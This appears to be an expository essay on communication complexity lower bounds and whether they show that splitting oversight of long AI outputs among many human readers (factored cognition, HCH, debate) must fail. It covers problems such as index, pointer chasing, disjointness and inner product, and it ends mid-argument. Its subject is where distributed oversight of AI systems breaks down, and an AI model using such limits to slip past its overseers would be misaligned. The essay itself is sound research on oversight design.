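# Do Worst-Case Communication Lower Bounds Apply to Structured Real-World Tasks?

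## What does a communication lower bound say about splitting up a task?

Communication complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much people or machines must communicate to answer a question when each holds only part of the data it depends on. The field began when Yao (1979), in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*, asked how many bits two people must exchange to work out a fact about two numbers when each knows only one of them. The field's best-known results are lower bounds, which prove that no scheme of messages can answer a given question with fewer than a stated number of bits. For some questions, that number is close to the size of the data.

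Computer scientists have used communication lower bounds to study chip layouts, data structures and data streams. More recently, the bounds have appeared in arguments about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. For instance, Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves that agreement among enough agents, or over enough objectives, requires an overhead that no amount of computing power removes. Another such argument concerns oversight, the job of checking whether an AI system's work or conduct is acceptable. Much AI work is too long for one person to check. The checking could be split among many people, but the bounds seem to imply that this must fail for some tasks.

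Suppose an AI system has written a thousand-page safety report on a chemical plant, with five hundred words on each page. A hundred readers take ten pages each, and each sends a fifty-word note to a coordinator, who sees only the notes and has to accept or reject the report. Each reader has only 5,000 words to read, and so does the coordinator.

Whether this works depends on the question. If the coordinator wants to know whether the report ever mentions a certain solvent, one word from each reader is enough. But suppose page 40 gives the pressure rating of a valve, and page 812 describes a procedure that exceeds it. Neither page looks wrong by itself. The reader of page 40 can't tell which of dozens of such details will matter, and can't fit them all into fifty words.

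AI safety researchers call this way of working factored cognition. Rafael Harth's sequence of posts *Factored Cognition* describes it as the recursive decomposition of difficult problems into simpler ones, where a worker whose piece is still too hard may split it again. The purest version is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A person with a short time to answer a question may pass subquestions to copies of themselves, who may do the same, and so on in an endless tree. In practice, AI models that imitate the person would replace the copies. This is attractive for safety because no worker ever does anything too big for a human to follow.

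### The two-party model

Yao's model has two parties, by custom Alice and Bob. Alice holds a string x of n bits, Bob holds a string y of n bits, and they want the answer to a yes-or-no question f(x, y) about the two together. The division of the data between them is the cut. A protocol is a set of rules, which they agree on beforehand, for who sends the next bit and how that bit depends on the sender's own string and the conversation so far. The cost of a protocol is the number of bits it uses on the worst pair of strings, and the communication complexity of f is the cost of the cheapest protocol that is right on every pair:

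D(f) = min over correct protocols π, of the max over all pairs (x, y), of the bits that π uses on (x, y).

D(f) never exceeds n + 1, because Alice can always send all of x and let Bob reply with the answer. It can be far smaller, as in Yao's example of deciding whether the sum of two numbers is odd or even, which takes one bit. A lower bound near n means that no protocol uses much less communication than sending all of x.

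A communication lower bound covers every possible protocol, including ones nobody has thought of, and the proof for one simple question shows how this is possible. Alice and Bob each hold a file of n bits and want to know whether the files match. Suppose some protocol never uses more than n − 1 bits. It then allows at most 2^(n−1) different conversations, but there are 2^n files that they might both hold. So there must be two different files, a and b, such that the conversation when both hold a is identical to the conversation when both hold b. Now give a to Alice and b to Bob. Each sees only their own file and the bits sent so far, so Alice sends what she would have sent if both held a, and Bob sends what he would have sent if both held b. The conversation is therefore the same as before and ends in "match", which is wrong because the files differ. *Communication and information complexity*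 (Braverman, 2022), a survey, gives the exact minimum as n + 1 bits, so no protocol does better than having Alice send her whole file and Bob reply with a one-bit answer.

The argument holds however clever Alice and Bob are, because Braverman's definition gives both of them unlimited computing power. The bounds are also unconditional, as Roughgarden (2015) stresses in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*. They do not rest on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP, as most hardness results in computer science do. They appeal to people who think about AI in large part because more capable models cannot overcome them.

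The protocols so far have been deterministic, with every bit fixed by the data and the earlier messages. In a randomised protocol, Alice and Bob may also flip coins, and the answer must be right with probability at least, say, two thirds. This probability is over the coin flips, and the protocol must reach it on every pair of strings. To check whether their files match, Alice and Bob can compare short random fingerprints of them, which reduces the communication from n + 1 bits to a number that grows only with the logarithm of n.

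In a one-way protocol, which is more restrictive, Alice sends a single message and Bob must answer from that message and his own string. The readers with their fifty-word notes work this way, and it can work very badly. One of Roughgarden's examples can be restated as a party of n people, where Alice and Bob both know who is acquainted with whom. Alice has a list of guests who all know each other, Bob has a list of guests none of whom know each other, and the task is to determine whether anyone is on both lists.

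If Alice can send only one message, the task takes on the order of n bits. If she and Bob can talk back and forth, Alice starts by naming someone on her list who knows fewer than half the remaining guests. If that guest is also on Bob's list, they are done. If not, they can rule out everyone the guest doesn't know, since everyone on Alice's list knows the guest, and at most half the party remains. If Alice has no such guest to name, Bob names someone on his list who knows at least half the remaining guests. If that guest isn't on Alice's list, they can rule out everyone the guest knows. When neither has anyone to name, the lists have nobody in common. Naming a guest takes about log n bits and each round halves the party, so the conversation takes on the order of (log n)² bits. For a million guests, that is hundreds of bits rather than about a million.

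A lower bound on one-way protocols is weak evidence against factored cognition in general. It applies when each reader sends one message and can't be asked anything further, but not when a coordinator can ask follow-up questions, such as asking the reader of page 40 about a valve.

### From two parties to a hundred readers

In oversight, the pages are the data, the allotment of pages to readers is the cut, the notes are the messages, and thinking isn't counted. A two-party bound still applies when there are a hundred readers. Alice can play the fifty readers who have the first 500 pages, and Bob can play the other fifty and the coordinator. Alice and Bob can do everything the hundred readers could do and more, because readers within each half can now confer without their messages being counted. So if Alice and Bob need k bits, the first fifty readers and the coordinator must exchange at least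 k bits too. If k is close to the full contents of 500 pages, and the coordinator asks no questions back, those fifty readers' notes must average nearly ten pages each.

This argument also shows that the bound applies to a question together with a particular way of splitting the input. The problem with the valve disappears if the same reader gets pages 40 and 812, and there is no bound at all if one reader gets all thousand pages. The communication model doesn't allow for that last option, but it is available wherever a single trusted reader can handle the whole text. How well a language model can do so is a matter of degree. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025), which derives bounds for teams of AI agents, starts from the observation that performance still falls as the text gets longer.

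The model's other large omission is computing time. Lower bounds still hold when computing time is limited, because the limit can't reduce the communication a task requires. But a protocol that uses few bits may not be practical, because working out which bits Alice should send could take more computation than any real reader can carry out. *Communication vs. computation* (2007) explores whether some problems can be solved with little communication or little computing time but not both. (The puzzle that prompted the work looked like such a problem but turned out to have a solution that needs little of either.) The model also assumes that Alice and Bob cooperate fully and have a protocol before they start, whereas real workers misunderstand each other and someone has to invent the protocol. Low communication complexity therefore doesn't guarantee that a task will split well in practice.

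### Can people factor hard problems at all?

The best-known dispute over factored cognition was about how well it works in practice. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued, in what Wentworth called an uncharitable rant, that HCH is an infinite bureaucracy and that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows how badly humans factor problems. As part of the evidence, Wentworth cited an experiment by Ought, a research organisation that studied factored cognition. Ought gave people programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each person worked for about five minutes, left notes in a shared document and passed the puzzle to the next person. By one participant's account, people spent their minutes catching up and repeating each other's work, until somebody ignored the document and solved the puzzle alone. Wentworth's other example was a business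 owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects their contract to be worse than one written by an owner with legal training.

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, replied that evidence from human institutions may not carry over. Real people have different interests, even when most of them mean to help, and economic theories of why markets are inefficient and why large firms exist depend on that difference. Real people are also expensive, and Dai asked whether coordination would still be scarce if one could add coordinators almost for free. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about twenty people, nearly all working toward the same goal, had plenty of coordination trouble. He added that prices not only align interests but also carry information about how best to produce things, which a group would need even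 if all its members shared one goal. Wentworth accepted another commenter's point that if every member of an organisation is a copy of one AI model, a good protocol needs to be devised only once, whereas a human organisation has to train everybody.

The communication complexity model already includes both of Wei Dai's differences, since the parties want the same thing and labour costs nothing. A task with a high lower bound therefore stays hard even for perfectly loyal copies in unlimited supply. No anecdote about companies can support a claim that strong. But most of Wentworth's evidence doesn't show a high lower bound. A Project Euler puzzle is a few lines long, and every participant could read it. They ran out of time to think, but none of them held data that the others lacked. The contract comes closer, because the relevant knowledge is split between two people.

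Nobody disputes that some problems factor well, since assembly lines prove it. But Wentworth also pointed out that a safety plan that relies on factoring can fail if even one subproblem along the way doesn't factor, and this point matters more for the bounds.

Harth models the question formally. An explanation of a statement s is a list of other statements, plus the statement that together they imply s. Each statement has a difficulty for a given human judge, who can directly check any statement with a difficulty of at most 1. Let D₀ be the set of statements the judge can check directly. D₁ adds the statements that have an explanation made up entirely of members of D₀, D₂ extends D₁ in the same way, and so on. Harth then considers an ideal form of debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. One debater supplies explanations, the other picks which statement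 to challenge, and the judge checks only the last statement picked. If the debaters have unlimited ability, an honest first debater can get the judge to accept the correct answer exactly when that answer is in one of the sets.

Harth found no such theorem for HCH, because there the workers have to find the decomposition themselves, and Harth suspects that finding it is most of the work. In Harth's account, HCH has a second handicap because workers can share insights only by turning them into text and back. Communication complexity measures something close to this, but the formal model doesn't count it separately. Harth insists that a statement is not a string of words and may depend on any amount of context. For example, "The procedure on page 812 respects every rating given earlier" is short but depends on eight hundred pages. The model includes all of that in one difficulty number, whose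 value the theory doesn't specify. A communication bound, where one exists, supplies part of that number.

### The objection

A communication lower bound establishes only that, for a particular question and a particular way of splitting the input, every protocol that is correct on all inputs uses at least a certain number of bits on some input. People who work with such results do not usually take them as a reason to give up. Roughgarden recommends knowing them so that one can focus on restating the problem, weakening the guarantee or restricting the inputs. In his example, a program needs memory proportional to the length of a data stream (or to the number of possible items, if that is smaller) to estimate even roughly how often the most frequent item occurs. But the proof uses streams in which no item occurs more than twice. People usually care about streams in which some items make up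 a sizeable share, and methods that use little memory can find those items.

The objection to using communication bounds against factored cognition is that oversight will follow the same pattern. It has four parts, and each concerns a different element of the definition.

- **Local structure.** The maximum in D(f) runs over all pairs of strings, and almost none of those look like a safety report. In a real report most of what bears on page 40 is near page 40, or a cross-reference leads to it.
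- **Approximate answers.** The protocol has to get f exactly right. An overseer may be content to learn that the report is sound in nearly all respects (although with a chemical plant one would like to know which respects are left over).
- **Random protocols.** D(f) is the cost without coins. A coordinator can pick pages at random and check them closely, and the matching files show how much coins can save. Some of the bounds hold against randomised protocols as well, so this part needs checking question by question.
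- **Shared priors.** In Roughgarden's definition neither party has any idea what the other's input is. Readers of a safety report know a good deal about chemical plants and about safety reports, and a note between them need carry only what is surprising. A reader who finds the usual valve with the usual rating can leave it out, and the coordinator will fill it in correctly, provided that what is usual elsewhere is also true of this plant.

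## Which tasks are provably hard to split, and is parity one of them?

Parity, whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, is easy to split. Suppose the coordinator wants to know whether the safety report contains an odd number of warnings. Each of the hundred readers counts the warnings on their own ten pages and sends one bit, for "odd" or "even", and the coordinator adds up the bits. This takes a hundred bits in total and always gives the right answer, no matter who gets which pages.

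Parity can be split up, although people often use it as an example of a task that can't, since every bit of the input matters. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied a model in which w AI agents divide an N-bit input equally and send each other one-word messages. They showed that on the order of w messages are necessary and sufficient to compute parity, so each agent sends about one message however long the input is. Splitting also saves time, because the agents process their portions in parallel and then combine their results in stages. This takes on the order of N/w + log w steps, while a single agent needs on the order of N.

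They also tried this with Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. Combining the agents' results in stages beat every other arrangement tested, including a majority vote among agents that had each read the whole string, and its lead grew as the strings got longer. Voting also does badly in theory, because if each voter can reason for only about log N steps, the number of voters has to grow exponentially in some power of N.

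### Three meanings of "parity-like"

A task may resemble parity in how much communication it requires, in its sensitivity, or in how little each part of the data reveals about the answer. A task can have one of these properties without the others.

For parity, the communication cost is tiny.

*On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (2019) defines a function's sensitivity at a given input as the number of single bits that would each change the answer if flipped. The function's overall sensitivity is the maximum over all inputs. A related measure, block sensitivity, counts non-overlapping groups of bits that would each change the answer if the whole group were flipped. This is closer to the safety report, where the natural unit is a sentence or a page. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, n, on every n-bit input.

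The remaining property is that the evidence is complementary, meaning that the parts reveal little or nothing separately but determine the answer together. If the bits are independent fair coin flips, someone who has seen all but one of them still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity. This depends on the bits' distribution. If ten bits are still unseen and each independently has only a 1% chance of being a one, the unseen bits contain an even number of ones about 91% of the time, so the parity of the bits already seen is good evidence of the overall parity.

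Parity is as sensitive as a function can be, and its evidence is perfectly complementary, yet it needs only one bit from each reader because a total splits into subtotals. Everything on a reader's ten pages matters, but only through the parity of those pages, a single bit that the reader knows to send without asking anyone. A task requires a lot of communication when many different facts about one part could matter, depending on what is in the other parts.

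The question of whether the report ever mentions a certain solvent also takes little communication to answer, and it is sensitive because, if no page mentions the solvent, adding a mention to any page would change the answer. But its evidence isn't complementary, because a single page that mentions the solvent is enough to answer yes.

High sensitivity makes parity vulnerable to mistakes, but it doesn't require more bits. Suppose each of the hundred readers independently reports the wrong parity 1% of the time. The coordinator's total would be right only about 57% of the time, because any odd number of mistakes makes it wrong. Having two people count each page would help, but longer notes might not.

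Parity is also considered hard in machine learning, but for an unrelated reason. The task there is to learn an unknown parity from examples. The learner sees random strings of length n, each labeled by whether the positions in a secret subset hold an odd number of ones, and has to predict the labels of new strings. Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps that reduce its errors on the examples. For large n and a typical secret subset, this fails in any reasonable amount of time. Any two different subsets give labels that agree on exactly half of all strings, so a guess with one position wrong does no better than a guess with every position wrong. Reducing errors in small steps therefore doesn't lead the network toward the secret subset.

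A student who knows some linear algebra can solve the same problem. Each example is a linear equation in n unknowns, modulo 2 (tracking only whether sums are odd or even), and about 2n random examples almost certainly determine the subset. The difficulty is therefore specific to one family of learning methods, and it lies in finding the rule. Once the readers know which positions matter, they can split the work as before and send one bit each.

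### Lookups, and the price of not asking

The valve on page 40 is an instance of the index problem. Alice holds a table of n yes-or-no facts, and Bob knows which entry is wanted and must give its value. If only Alice may send messages, she needs to send on the order of n bits, even if both may use randomness and Bob may sometimes be wrong. Roughgarden credits the result to Kremer and colleagues (1999) and proves it mostly by counting.

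Suppose Alice's table is filled in with fair coin flips, Bob's entry is chosen uniformly at random, and Alice sends at most n/10 bits by some fixed rule. She has at most 2^(n/10) different messages. Each message determines what Bob would answer for every possible entry, so it amounts to a guess at the whole table. For Bob to be wrong on fewer than a quarter of the entries, that guess must differ from Alice's real table in fewer than n/4 places. Each guess is that close to at most about 2^(0.861n) tables, so at most about 2^(0.961n) tables are that close to at least one guess. This is less than half of the 2^n possible tables once n is around 300 or more. So on at least half the tables, Bob is wrong at least a quarter of the time, and the overall error rate is at least one in eight.

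Letting the protocol flip coins doesn't help, because a randomised protocol amounts to picking a deterministic protocol at random. If every deterministic protocol of this length errs at least an eighth of the time on these random inputs, so does any random mixture of them, and the mixture must err at least that often on some particular input. Yao introduced this step, and most lower bounds against randomised protocols rely on it. To use it, one finds a hard distribution, meaning a way of drawing inputs at random on which every deterministic protocol with little communication often errs. Roughgarden notes that the error rate of one in eight can be changed to any other fixed rate below one half, because Alice and Bob could repeat a protocol a fixed number of times and take the majority answer, which would multiply the communication only by a constant.

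The index problem stops being hard if Bob may send the first message. He can name one of n entries in about log n bits, and Alice replies with one more, for a total of 21 bits when there are a million facts. The problem also has very low sensitivity, because only the wanted entry or one of the roughly log n bits that identify it can flip the answer. In the one-way setting, it is therefore the opposite of parity, since it requires a lot of communication despite its low sensitivity.

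One question back is enough for one lookup, but a lookup may lead to another. Suppose Alice and Bob each have one volume of a two-volume safety report. An entry in Alice's volume refers to an entry in Bob's, which refers to another in Alice's, and so on. Following such a chain is called pointer chasing. Formally, each party holds a list of n entries, each a number from 1 to n. Alice looks up entry 1 in her list, Bob looks up the result in his, and they keep alternating. Their task is to find the number they reach after k steps. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) describes the obvious protocol, in which the parties take turns announcing the next number. This takes k messages of about log n bits each.

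Nisan and Wigderson (1993) proved in *Rounds in communication complexity revisited* that allowing one fewer message can exponentially increase the number of bits exchanged, even for randomised protocols. For pointer chasing with only k − 1 messages, they showed that a deterministic protocol needs at least on the order of n − k log n bits. For lists of a million entries and a chain of ten steps, Alice and Bob need about 200 bits if they can exchange ten messages, but a deterministic protocol limited to nine messages needs on the order of a million.

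Randomness helps somewhat when the parties have one message too few. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024), which sharpens the known lower bounds, describes a randomised protocol by Nisan and Wigderson that uses k − 1 messages and on the order of (n/k + k) log n bits. In the example, that is about two million bits, compared with 20 million for sending a whole list. The best randomised lower bound is on the order of n/k + k, or about 100,000 bits here. *A Tight Lower Bound on Distributed Random Walk Computation* (2011) states that, with one round too few, the parties can do essentially no better than have Alice send everything she knows. This is a fair description for short chains but an overstatement for longer ones, because the randomised protocol saves a factor of about k until k gets close to √n.

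Fischer and colleagues found that when the number of messages is unlimited, the obvious protocol is close to the best possible. Any randomised protocol with a small enough constant error rate needs on the order of k log(n/k) bits. This also means that for chains longer than about √n steps (a thousand steps in lists of a million entries), a missing message hardly matters, because following the chain takes so many bits anyway.

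A coordinator that can ask follow-up questions may still fail at pointer chasing if its number of rounds is fixed. Two rounds are plenty for the valve, whose rating is one lookup away, but they can fail badly on a chain of ten cross-references, even though each step is trivial. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the same pattern when agents holding different facts answered questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" A question with k links needs on the order of k messages in the worst case, and adding agents doesn't shorten the wait for an answer.

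### Disjointness

Some questions require a lot of communication even when the parties can exchange as many messages as they like. The best-known is disjointness, which asks whether two sets have no element in common. *Non-locality and Communication Complexity* (Buhrman, Cleve and colleagues, 2009) gives an everyday example in which Alice and Bob each have a diary with n time slots and want to find one when both are free. The disjointness problem asks only whether such a slot exists. In the chemical plant, two contractors might each list the valves they plan to shut tonight, and the safety officer wants to know whether any valve is on both lists.

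Without coins, the protocol needs n + 1 bits, the same as for comparing two files. *The Story of Set Disjointness* (Chattopadhyay and Pitassi, 2010) proves this with an argument similar to the one about the files. Consider the 2^n cases in which Bob is free exactly when Alice is busy. If two of them led to the same conversation, swapping Bob's diaries between them would create a shared free slot in at least one, but the protocol would still answer that there is none. The 2^n cases therefore need 2^n different conversations, and the protocol needs at least one more for diaries that share a free slot.

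Random fingerprints greatly reduce the communication needed to compare files, but they don't do the same for diaries. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and then Razborov, proved around 1992 that disjointness takes on the order of n bits even for randomised protocols with unlimited rounds of messages. According to *Information complexity of the AND function in the two-Party, and multiparty settings* (2017), the number of bits needed for long inputs approaches about 0.4827n as the permitted error shrinks toward zero. A year of working hours has about 4,000 half-hour slots, so comparing two diaries would take around 1,900 bits, about half of what is needed without randomness.

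Chattopadhyay and Pitassi also describe the hard distribution in Razborov's proof. Each diary has about a quarter of its slots free. With probability 3/4 the diaries have no free slot in common, and otherwise they have exactly one. The evidence is perfectly complementary, because whichever slots Alice has free, her chance of sharing one with Bob is one in four. She can't tell which of her roughly n/4 free slots might be shared, and a random check of a few slots will probably miss it.

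The bound has practical limits. It depends on the lists being long. Hunter, Milojević and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions*, cite a randomised protocol by Håstad and Wigderson that compares two lists of ℓ elements using a number of bits proportional to ℓ, regardless of how many elements there are to choose from. If each contractor plans to shut twenty valves, the number of bits depends on those twenty and not on the ten thousand valves in the plant. The bound also depends on the two sets being related. Hunter and colleagues give a short proof that if Alice's and Bob's sets are drawn independently, about √n bits are enough for any fixed error rate. Finally, even when a shared element is hard to find, it is easy to confirm, because anyone who already knows which valve is on both lists can name it in about log n bits, and each contractor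 can check.

### Inner product and the discrepancy argument

Inner product mod 2 is the problem of deciding whether the number of slots in which Alice and Bob are both free is odd or even. It is the hard problem most closely related to parity, and the proof of its bound shows how strong these results can be, though nobody would ask this question about diaries and it is difficult to think of an overseer who would need the answer.

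With x and y as strings of n bits, the function is

IP(x, y) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ, modulo 2.

The only change from plain parity is that each term depends on one bit from Alice and one from Bob. Alice can't compute a subtotal, because whether each of her bits counts depends on Bob's matching bit. If one worker held both bits of each pair, the problem would be plain parity again. When both strings are all ones, changing any of the 2n bits flips the answer, so the function is as sensitive there as parity. If Bob's string is random, Alice can't use her own string to predict the answer better than chance, unless hers is all zeros.

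The proof, as Buhrman and colleagues present it, starts from a table with a row for each of Alice's strings, a column for each of Bob's, and the right answer in each cell. A deterministic protocol that uses c bits cuts this table into at most 2^c rectangles. A rectangle consists of the cells where a set of rows meets a set of columns, which need not be adjacent. Alice and Bob exchange the same messages for every cell in a rectangle, so the protocol gives the same answer in all of them. For the protocol to do well, its rectangles must contain mostly ones or mostly zeros.

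Discrepancy measures how lopsided a rectangle can be. For a function f and a distribution μ over inputs,

disc(f) = max over rectangles R, of |μ(R and f = 1) − μ(R and f = 0)|.

In other words, take the probability that the input falls in R and the answer is 1, subtract the probability that it falls in R and the answer is 0, and find the rectangle where the difference is largest in either direction. Within one rectangle, the protocol's right answers can outweigh its wrong ones by at most disc(f). If the protocol is right with probability ½ + ε overall, its right answers outweigh its wrong ones by 2ε, and summing over the rectangles gives

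2ε ≤ 2^c × disc(f).

It remains to show that every rectangle in the inner product table is nearly balanced when x and y are uniformly random. Write +1 in each cell where the answer is even and −1 where it is odd. Each row is now a parity function, because Alice's string picks out a subset of Bob's bits and the row records the parity of that subset. Two different rows agree in exactly half the columns, which is the same fact that defeats gradient descent. As vectors, the rows are therefore at right angles to each other, and each has length 2^(n/2). A result known as Lindsey's lemma uses this to show that the entries in a rectangle A × B add up to at most √(|A| × |B| × 2^n) in absolute value. Since A and B have at most 2^n members each, the sum is at most 2^(3n/2). The whole table has 2^(2n) cells, each equally likely, so

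disc(IP) ≤ 2^(3n/2) / 2^(2n) = 2^(−n/2).

For n = 1,000, the discrepancy is at most 2^(−500). If Alice and Bob exchange up to 400 bits, 2ε is at most 2^400 × 2^(−500) = 2^(−100). The protocol's right answers then exceed its wrong ones by less than one part in 10^30, which is almost no better than guessing. To be right two thirds of the time, they need at least 499 bits. By Yao's step, the same limits hold for randomised protocols, so these also need at least about n/2 bits to compute inner product.

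Roughly 400 bits would also be too few to settle disjointness reliably for a large number of slots, but even two bits are enough to do slightly better than guessing. Alice and Bob pick one slot at random and tell each other whether they are free then. If both are free, they answer that they have a slot in common. Otherwise they toss a coin weighted very slightly toward "nothing in common". With the right weighting, they are correct with probability at least ½ + 1/(4n) on every pair of diaries, where n is the number of slots. For a thousand slots, the advantage over guessing is only one in 4,000, but that is vastly more than 400 bits can achieve for inner product.

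This small edge is also why discrepancy can't prove the bound for disjointness. The method rules out even protocols that barely beat guessing, and disjointness has protocols that achieve this with little communication. *Communication Lower Bounds Using Dual Polynomials* (2008) describes the method's strength as also its weakness, and notes that disjointness has high discrepancy despite needing on the order of n bits. Discrepancy bounds can also be far below n. *No Constant-Cost Protocol for Point–Line Incidence* (2026) uses the method to show that the communication needed to decide whether a point lies on a line grows with the size of the input, but its lower bound is only on the order of log n.

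## Does the hardness appear only on worst-case inputs?

A worst-case bound cannot rest on a single pair of strings that no real task would produce. If only one pair were hard, Alice and Bob could agree on its answer beforehand, and they could do the same for a longer list of exceptions.

If a question needs k bits in the worst case, any protocol that uses at most k − 2 bits must be unreliable on more than 2^(k−3) pairs, where reliable means right at least two thirds of the time. To see why, suppose such a protocol is unreliable on only M pairs, and Alice and Bob have a list of them. Alice uses one bit to tell Bob whether her string occurs in the list. If it does, she sends its position in about log M bits, and Bob, who now knows both strings, replies with the answer. If it doesn't, they run the protocol. This combination is reliable on every pair, so it must need at least k bits in the worst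 case, which is only possible if M is more than 2^(k−3).

That is a huge number of pairs, but it can still be a tiny share of all possible pairs. There are 2^2000 possible pairs of 1,000-bit strings, while k is at most 1,001. We therefore can't tell from the number of hard pairs alone whether anyone is likely to encounter one.

### Yao's minimax principle

Yao's minimax principle gives a better answer. It is based on a game in which Alice and Bob pick a deterministic protocol that uses fewer than k bits, and an opponent picks a pair of input strings. The opponent wins if the protocol gives the wrong answer on that pair. Both sides may choose at random, which means that Alice and Bob use a randomised protocol and the opponent draws the input from a distribution.

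If the question needs k bits, then whatever randomised protocol Alice and Bob commit to, the opponent can find a pair on which it errs more than a third of the time. The opponent might need a different pair for each protocol, though, so this doesn't yet give a single distribution that is bad for all of them. The missing step is John von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second gives no advantage as long as both sides may randomise. The opponent can therefore commit first, to one distribution, and still win more than a third of the time against every protocol that uses fewer than k bits. In symbols,

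R_ε(f) = max over distributions μ, of D_ε^μ(f),

where R_ε(f) is the cost of the cheapest randomised protocol that errs with probability at most ε on every pair, and D_ε^μ(f) is the cost of the cheapest deterministic protocol that errs with probability at most ε when the pair comes from μ.

The proof for the index problem used only one direction of this, from a hard distribution to a randomised bound. The course notes *Minimax Principle* call that direction easy, perhaps even trivial. The other direction turns every randomised bound into a hard distribution, which rules out the possibility that the hardness comes only from a freak input.

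Lower bounds that hold only for deterministic protocols can depend on worst-case inputs, and the bound for comparing two files does. Without randomness, checking whether two n-bit files are identical takes n + 1 bits of communication. In the fingerprint protocol that Roughgarden describes, Alice picks random subsets of the positions in her file and sends the parity of each, and Bob compares these with the parities for his own file. With ten subsets, two different files pass as identical with probability 1 in 1,024. If the files are drawn from any known distribution, the average error over all choices of subsets is still at most 1 in 1,024, so at least one fixed choice does that well, and Alice and Bob can use it without randomness. The problem is therefore easy on every distribution if a small error is allowed, and hard only if the protocol must be deterministic and correct on every pair.

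The principle guarantees that a hard distribution exists, but it doesn't describe one. Roughgarden calls finding it "a bit of a dark art".

### Inner product is hard on coin flips

Inner product mod 2 is hard even when both strings are uniformly random, because that is the distribution used in the discrepancy proof.

That proof gave a bound of about n/2 bits. *Error-Correcting Data Structures* (2008) contains a sharper one. For uniformly random strings, a protocol that is right with probability ½ + β needs at least

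n − 2 log(1/(2β)) bits.

The bound improves because the rectangles divide the table among them, whereas the simpler argument treats each one as if it could be as large as the whole table. For strings of 1,000 bits, being right two thirds of the time takes at least 997 bits of communication. With 900 bits, nine tenths of a string's length, the fraction of right answers exceeds the fraction of wrong ones by less than 10^-15, which is barely better than guessing.

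*New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* also shows that the average number of bits an always-correct protocol for inner product needs, taken over all pairs, is within a constant of n. The hardness of inner product is therefore not limited to a few worst-case pairs.

### Disjointness is hard only when the sets are related

Disjointness is trivial when the inputs are independent coin flips. If Alice and Bob are each free in each slot with probability 1/2, any given slot suits both with probability 1/4. With 100 slots, the chance that no slot suits both is (3/4)^100, less than one in a trillion, so they can answer that they have a slot in common without exchanging any bits.

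With smaller sets, the answer is uncertain. If there are 10,000 slots and each diary has a random 100 of them free, the two diaries share no free slot about 37% of the time. Babai, Frankl and Simon (1986), in *Complexity classes in communication complexity theory*, proved a lower bound on the order of √n bits for disjointness, and random sets of about √n elements are enough to prove it. But such sets can't give a bound near n, because Alice can send a list of her 100 free slots.

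No other choice of independent sets makes the problem much harder, because Hunter and colleagues showed that about √n bits are enough for all of them. Babai and colleagues had already come within a factor of log n of this. *Disjointness over product distributions* (Harsha and Rattan, 2011) explains a protocol that uses on the order of √n log n bits. Alice and Bob both know the distribution of Alice's diary, but Bob doesn't know the diary itself. If she has at most √n free slots, she lists them and Bob answers. Otherwise they use shared coins to draw a sequence of imaginary diaries from the same distribution, keeping only those with more than √n free slots. Bob finds the first one that has no free slot in common with his own diary and sends its number in the sequence. He is busy in all of the imaginary diary's free slots, so they both cross those slots out and repeat the procedure with the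 rest. Each round removes more than √n slots, so there are at most √n rounds.

Each number Bob sends takes only about log n bits. If finding a diary that avoids his would take a number much too large for that, such diaries must be very rare. Alice's real diary comes from the same distribution, so Bob can answer that he and Alice share a slot, and he will seldom be wrong.

This last step works only if the two diaries are independent, because Bob judges Alice's real diary by the imaginary ones. In Razborov's hard distribution, the real diaries have no slot in common three quarters of the time, but imaginary diaries drawn without regard to Bob's would almost always share a slot with his. Bob would therefore conclude that he and Alice share a slot, and he would be wrong three quarters of the time.

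Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck (2015), in *Correlation in Hard Distributions in Communication Complexity*, measured how closely related the two sets are by their mutual information, the average number of bits that one set reveals about the other. When the mutual information is at most k bits, disjointness requires at most on the order of √(n(k+1)) bits of communication, and some distributions require that many. For 10,000 slots, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 bits for unrelated diaries and 1,000 bits when k is about 100. A lower bound on the order of n therefore requires mutual information on the order of n. Razborov's distribution meets this condition, with about 0.12 bits of mutual information per slot.

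For other questions, the communication required can jump sharply as the two inputs become more correlated. Bottesch and colleagues proved that some questions about n-bit strings require on the order of n bits of communication in general, but only on the order of log n bits under every distribution where the mutual information between the inputs is below n/1000.

Related sets are common in practice. Two contractors might negotiate which valves each will shut so that they never shut the same one. If a safety officer then wants to know whether one valve ended up on both lists by mistake, the problem is very close to Razborov's setting. But if each contractor kept to their own side of the main road, and both know this, they only have to report any exceptions. The problem is hard only when the lists are long and no simple rule determines which valves go on which list.

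### Combining mildly hard questions

Mathematicians can also build a very hard distribution from a mildly hard one. They start with a yes-or-no question that protocols that use little communication answer correctly only two thirds of the time on some distribution. They then draw n independent copies of it and ask whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. Combining answers this way is called XOR, and results about it are called XOR lemmas.

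If Alice and Bob treat the copies separately, and are right on one with probability ½ + a/2 and on another with probability ½ + b/2, they get the XOR of the two right with probability ½ + ab/2, because the XOR is right when both answers are right or both are wrong. The advantages multiply, so an advantage of 1/3 on each copy, which means being right two thirds of the time, shrinks to about one in 3.5 billion for the XOR of twenty copies.

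But Alice and Bob have all the copies in front of them at once and could try to make their mistakes coincide, in which case the advantages need not multiply. Yu (2022), in *Strong XOR Lemma for Communication with Bounded Rounds*, proved that this hardly helps when the number of messages is small. Suppose that with r messages, being right two thirds of the time on one copy takes C bits. Then with r messages, being right with probability even ½ + 2^(−n) on the XOR of n copies takes at least

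n × (C / r^(O(r)) − 1) bits.

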